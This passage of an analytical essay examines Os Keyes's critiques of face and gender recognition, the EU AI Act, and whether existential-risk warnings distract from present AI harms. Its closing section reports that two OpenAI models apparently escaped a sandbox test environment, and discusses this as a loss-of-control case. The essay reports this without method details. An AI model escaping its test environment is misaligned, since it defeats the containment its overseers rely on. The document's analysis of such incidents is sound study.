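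Small scale makes complaining easier, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse. If a landlord with 500 tenants puts a face scanner on the front door, the tenants may know whom to blame but still have to use it.

*Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) offers more technical suggestions. Keyes and Creel complain that feminist critics of AI often critique systems without building new ones, and they follow the example of the philosopher Alison Adam, who did both in the 1990s. One suggestion is federated learning, in which people's data stay on their own devices and the devices share only what a model has learned from the data. A central developer usually still decides what the model should learn, so Keyes and Creel prefer a multitask version in which participants can set their own goals.

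Under ordinary federated learning, the insurer in *Counting the Countless* would not see customers' shopping receipts, but it could still base their prices on whether they eat fried chicken. The multitask version would let customers pursue other goals, but the insurer could still set prices. Keyes and Creel call the method a partial solution and say that it does not change whose knowledge society values. Even so, calling it a partial solution is a change of emphasis from 2019, when Keyes refused to train data scientists.

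Keyes wants to make both the development and the use of face recognition illegal. They told VentureBeat in 2019 that they knew of no benefit to humanity from the technology that people could not achieve by other means. The interviewer raised a police trial in Delhi that had reportedly found missing children. Keyes answered that the technology performs badly on children, and that a search system would depend on parents never lying and police never misusing it. They said that once the cameras existed, the authorities would use them to look for terrorists, and then for anyone who looked "a bit funny".

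Keyes can consistently criticize universal solutions and support a legal ban on face recognition if the objection is to imposing one system on everybody, since a ban imposes no system. But a ban applies to everyone, including communities that want the technology, so Keyes has to rely on the claim that face recognition cannot stay local or harmless.

As second-best measures, Keyes proposed that datasets require explicit consent, allow people to withdraw and have an expiry date, and that a public body inspect face recognition products before any government agency could buy them. Keyes said these rules would make the technology "less actively bad". They are reformist by Keyes's own standard, and the inspections would need something like an audit.

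### What companies withdrew

Decisions by Google and Microsoft soon contradicted Keyes's 2019 claim that data science answers criticism only by extending surveillance. In February 2020 Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from labelling people in pictures as "man" or "woman", saying that appearance does not reveal gender, as Keyes had argued. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that guessed gender, age and emotion. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them.

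Companies also gave up some sales. In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and in 2021 extended the suspension until further notice. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

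Criticism, including audits of bias, can make companies remove a feature or turn away a customer. But these withdrawals were limited. Microsoft kept face identification for approved customers, and kept some of the retired features for an app that describes the world to blind people. Amazon kept a male-or-female label but advised against using it for decisions that affect people's rights or access to services. By 2023 IBM had a contract for a British government biometrics platform that was due to include face matching. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, continued to sell to police. A voluntary withdrawal binds only the company that makes it, and only for as long as that company chooses, which is a good reason to want a law.

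### The European campaign and the AI Act

In April 2021, as the European Commission prepared its first proposal for regulating AI, Keyes launched a campaign with the rights groups All Out, Access Now and Reclaim Your Face, according to FairPlanet's *EU prompted to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation*. The petition, hosted by Access Now, called for an EU ban on government and company use of software that predicts gender or sexual orientation from a person's name, looks, voice or movements. It warned that travellers could be stopped at airports because the software's prediction didn't match their passports, and that police in repressive countries could search camera footage for people they assumed to be gay.

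Some 30,000 people signed the call for a ban, and Alexandra Geese drafted a supporting letter that 33 other members of the European Parliament signed, Asher-Schapiro reported in *EU urged to ban 'discriminatory' AI tools that detect gender or sexuality* (2021). Keyes told Asher-Schapiro that any gender recognition system would add to bias. In a statement quoted in HOLO's *Os Keyes in Support of Banning Algorithmic Detection of Gender* (2021), they said the technology makes decisions about gender "a lot more difficult to challenge". In June the EU's privacy regulators recommended a ban on using biometrics to sort people by gender, ethnicity or political or sexual orientation, according to Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021).

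The campaign won half of what it asked for. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the bans took effect on 2 February 2025. One forbids software that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover gender, so a shop or an advertiser may still use AGR, subject to other law and to a duty to inform the people it classifies.

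The Act also forbids building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, and it bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Searching recorded footage for a face remains legal under stricter conditions, but police may not identify people by face in public in real time, except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or other grave threat, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Keyes predicted in 2019 that a system for finding missing children would later be used to find terrorists and then other people. The law shows how readily legislators accept such further uses, though it isn't evidence of a gradual slide, because the EU allowed all these exceptions at once.

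For many systems that it doesn't ban, the Act relies on the approach that Keyes mocked in *A Mulching Proposal*. It classes software that sorts people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics as high-risk, although it is unclear whether this covers gender. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. They may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to extend that permission to AI systems generally, and to postpone the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did not propose to ban gender recognition. The permission comes with safeguards, but it makes fairness a legal reason to process more sensitive data, much as Keyes had feared.

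### People who cannot refuse

A ban on future systems does little for people already affected by existing ones. Someone who has lost benefits because of a false fraud alert needs a quick appeal, and perhaps a more accurate program, long before a legislature abolishes automated fraud detection. The researchers Keyes criticised in 2020 were trying to replace autism assessments that they considered slow and expensive. An adult who cannot afford an assessment gains nothing if critics stop the software without changing anything else.

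Keyes can reply that each repair helps a bad system survive. But without repairs, the people the system harms now would have to wait for a ban, and the records in Washington and Brussels suggest that the wait could be long. The reply is most convincing where a ban is achievable soon, or where the repair itself requires more surveillance.

Keyes has also warned against criticism that consists only of refusal. On The Good Robot, they said they found it hard to regard work as feminist if it "exists only to tear down and not to rebuild". They said they would rather give hope to 20 undergraduates than be cited in 20 articles. They added that any solution to face recognition must also help the poorly paid online workers who label the data.

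The people in the HRT dataset had no chance to refuse, and a ban would not remove their faces from papers already published. Keyes and Austin decided that once they had found these people, they had a duty to tell them. They traced 29 of the videos and wrote to seven people to explain what had happened to their images and offer to answer questions, but none replied.

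## Since 2023: existential risk and the charge of distraction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including executives of companies that build AI. Critics answered that such warnings distract from the harm AI does now. This argument resembles Keyes's case against fairness campaigns so closely that a reader might assume Keyes had made it too.

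Keyes is not known to have discussed existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, in any essay, paper or dated remark. Nor are they known to have discussed longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Keyes mentions none of these subjects on their website, where they describe their AI research as being about gender, disability and power. They were once a guest on Vice's podcast Cyber. The producers' description refers to AI's "actual dangers" and "hard limits", but that wording is not Keyes's and doesn't indicate what they thought about extinction.

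### What Keyes's premises imply

Parts of the distraction argument follow from what Keyes has said about other subjects, although this is an inference and Keyes might reject it. One premise is that the way people describe a problem can do discursive harm. If people understand "AI risk" as the risk that a future system escapes human control, an insurer's food tracker no longer counts as an AI risk, even if nobody cares less about insurance. The relevant experts become the people who understand the most advanced models, who mostly work for the companies that make them. A tenant with a face scanner on the front door has little to contribute on that question.

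Keyes also complains that fairness campaigns cast the technology industry as a rescuer. An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone, and then offers a safer AI, takes on much the same role.

A third premise concerns blame. In the interview that Mackereth published, Keyes said that if people treat algorithms as "their own thing", they cannot hold the developers responsible. People harmed by the technology may then blame themselves and decide they should live differently. Talk of an AI with its own goals could have the same effect by drawing attention away from the company that built and released it.

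None of these premises implies that the risk of extinction is small, and they don't count against everyone who warns of it. The complaint about rescuers applies to a company that sells safer AI, but hardly to someone who wants the company to stop. Like Keyes, some people who fear extinction would rather stop a technology than improve it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in AI development.

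### Three claims in one argument

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the distraction argument explicitly in a 2023 essay for Undark. He knew many of the people who signed the statement and thought most of them were sincere. His argument combines three claims that each need different evidence.

One argument for the charge of distraction is that money and attention are finite. Calo accepts that society could in theory deal with both present and future dangers, but says that in practice prioritizing one takes away from the other. This is true, but warnings of extinction can also increase the total attention people pay to AI. Suppose present harms receive 60% of that attention, and the warnings cut their share to 40%. Present harms would still receive as much attention as before if the total grew by half.

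Calo also claims that the warnings take attention from present harms, including biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and AI's energy use. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) suggests a psychological reason, that any lesser problem looks trivial next to annihilation: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie say in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the warnings could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers.

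Calo also claims that AI companies gain from talk of extinction. He predicts that action against it would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, all of which cost far less than repairing the damage AI does now. He adds that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a product that could end humanity must be powerful enough to be worth buying. Governments may also regulate less if they fear that a rival will build the technology first. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, made a related point to KQED, describing AI's boosters and doomsayers as two sides of one coin.

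A company's motive to exaggerate a danger is a reason to check its warnings, but not proof that they are false. Companies also have a motive to play the danger down. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Anyone who dismisses the industry's warnings because of who profits should be just as suspicious of its reassurances.

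### Whether the warnings change what the public worries about

The best evidence on Calo's second claim comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

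Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. Reading about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. It raised their rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the warnings also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

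| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the greater chance of a false positive. After that, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The only sign of distraction, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

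This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could rate every danger highly and never had to shift attention from one to another. They also read the headlines once, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

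Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see where they fit into the story. They conclude that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about more immediate harms.

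### Whether they change what institutions do

Few of the critics were mainly worried about survey respondents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit to Hoes and Gilardi's result, which does not show how warnings affect political agendas, funding, regulators or the choice of experts. The evidence on those questions is much weaker.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the distraction argument into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present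 harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible.

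Their version answers Calo's simplest claim, that attention is finite, only briefly, by saying that attention is not always zero-sum. The Californian example does not settle that point. The bills Newsom signed show that a state can legislate on present harms while it debates catastrophic ones, but they do not show what else legislators would have done with the time they spent on the bill he vetoed.

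Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review of five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Prominent advocates gained followers at least as fast as before.

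The search data were mixed. The review used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 related topics. For ten, the effect could have been zero. Searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive, since climate change may have taken some attention from air pollution.

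Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk were related to existential risk, and only one dealt with matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies act, but it meant that heads of government gave their time to one set of problems.

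The main weakness of these figures is that interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Present harms could have received more money and attention than before, but less than they would have without the warnings. To find out, researchers would need to follow particular budgets, committee hearings or grant programmes and compare them with similar ones that the warnings did not reach. The people who have studied the question so far also favour one side of the dispute. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, and the 2023 review came from someone who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about existential risk.

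If Keyes's premises are right, people could stay just as worried about biased software and yet come to believe that AI companies are the right people to fix it. Nobody in this debate has tested this. An experiment could show people the same headlines and then ask whom they would put on a regulator's board, or whether they would ban a harmful product or make it safer.

### Why distraction would not settle the argument

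*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It includes the most common reply, that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one causal connection, arguing that social and political harm from existing systems can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds an AI that escapes control. For example, disinformation could make it harder for governments to cooperate during a nuclear crisis or a pandemic.

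The two kinds of risk may also share some remedies. Richards and colleagues, who think the focus on extinction is harmful, say that work on surveillance, manipulation and military misuse would also help against long-term dangers. But Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may help people now and do nothing about an AI that escapes control. Shared remedies might not satisfy Keyes either. A compulsory safety test before release could catch both biased and dangerous models, but it could also give a seal of approval to a product that Keyes thinks nobody should sell.

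A more basic reply is that a warning can distract people and still be true. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone alive, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives, which would justify a fair amount of distraction. Calo's argument therefore also depends on the risk being low, which he states but barely defends. His critics also have more to prove, since evidence that warnings do not distract anyone doesn't show that the warnings are correct. Multiplying a guessed probability by the world's population is also dangerous, because it lets a speculative harm outweigh almost any documented one.

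AlgorithmWatch (2025), an organisation that works mainly on the present effects of AI, stands between the two camps. It takes long-term risks seriously, but complains that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent regulation. On this view, the dispute is about how much attention each kind of risk deserves, which depends on how likely the worst outcomes are.

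### A model that leaves its test environment

Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from the models of the day to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". That claim was harder to make by the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, then signed an open letter in July asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

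The letter only partly fits the claim that companies gain from such warnings. Its signatories work in the industry and propose tools as the answer, which is close to what Keyes disliked about fairness campaigns. But slower development would cost their employers money. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, went further, saying that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems and putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. That estimate may make the technology sound impressive, but someone promoting a company as the solution would not normally say that it lacks a plan.

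The escape fits both sides of the old division. It was a security failure at a particular company, of a kind that regulators can investigate now, and also a small example of the loss of control that people had feared from future systems. Escaping one test environment is still far from defeating every attempt at containment. Keyes's point about blame applies here too, because saying that the models escaped blames them, although people at OpenAI built them, set up the environment and decided to run the test.

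Present and future harms are therefore harder to separate than they were in 2023, but harm from software that escapes control is still distinct from harm from software that does what its operators want. Better containment would not help with the second kind, such as when an airport scanner misclassifies a transgender traveller or an insurer tracks a customer's every meal. The mulching machine in Keyes's satire, which passed a test for fairness, would also pass one for containment because it never escapes anyone's control.
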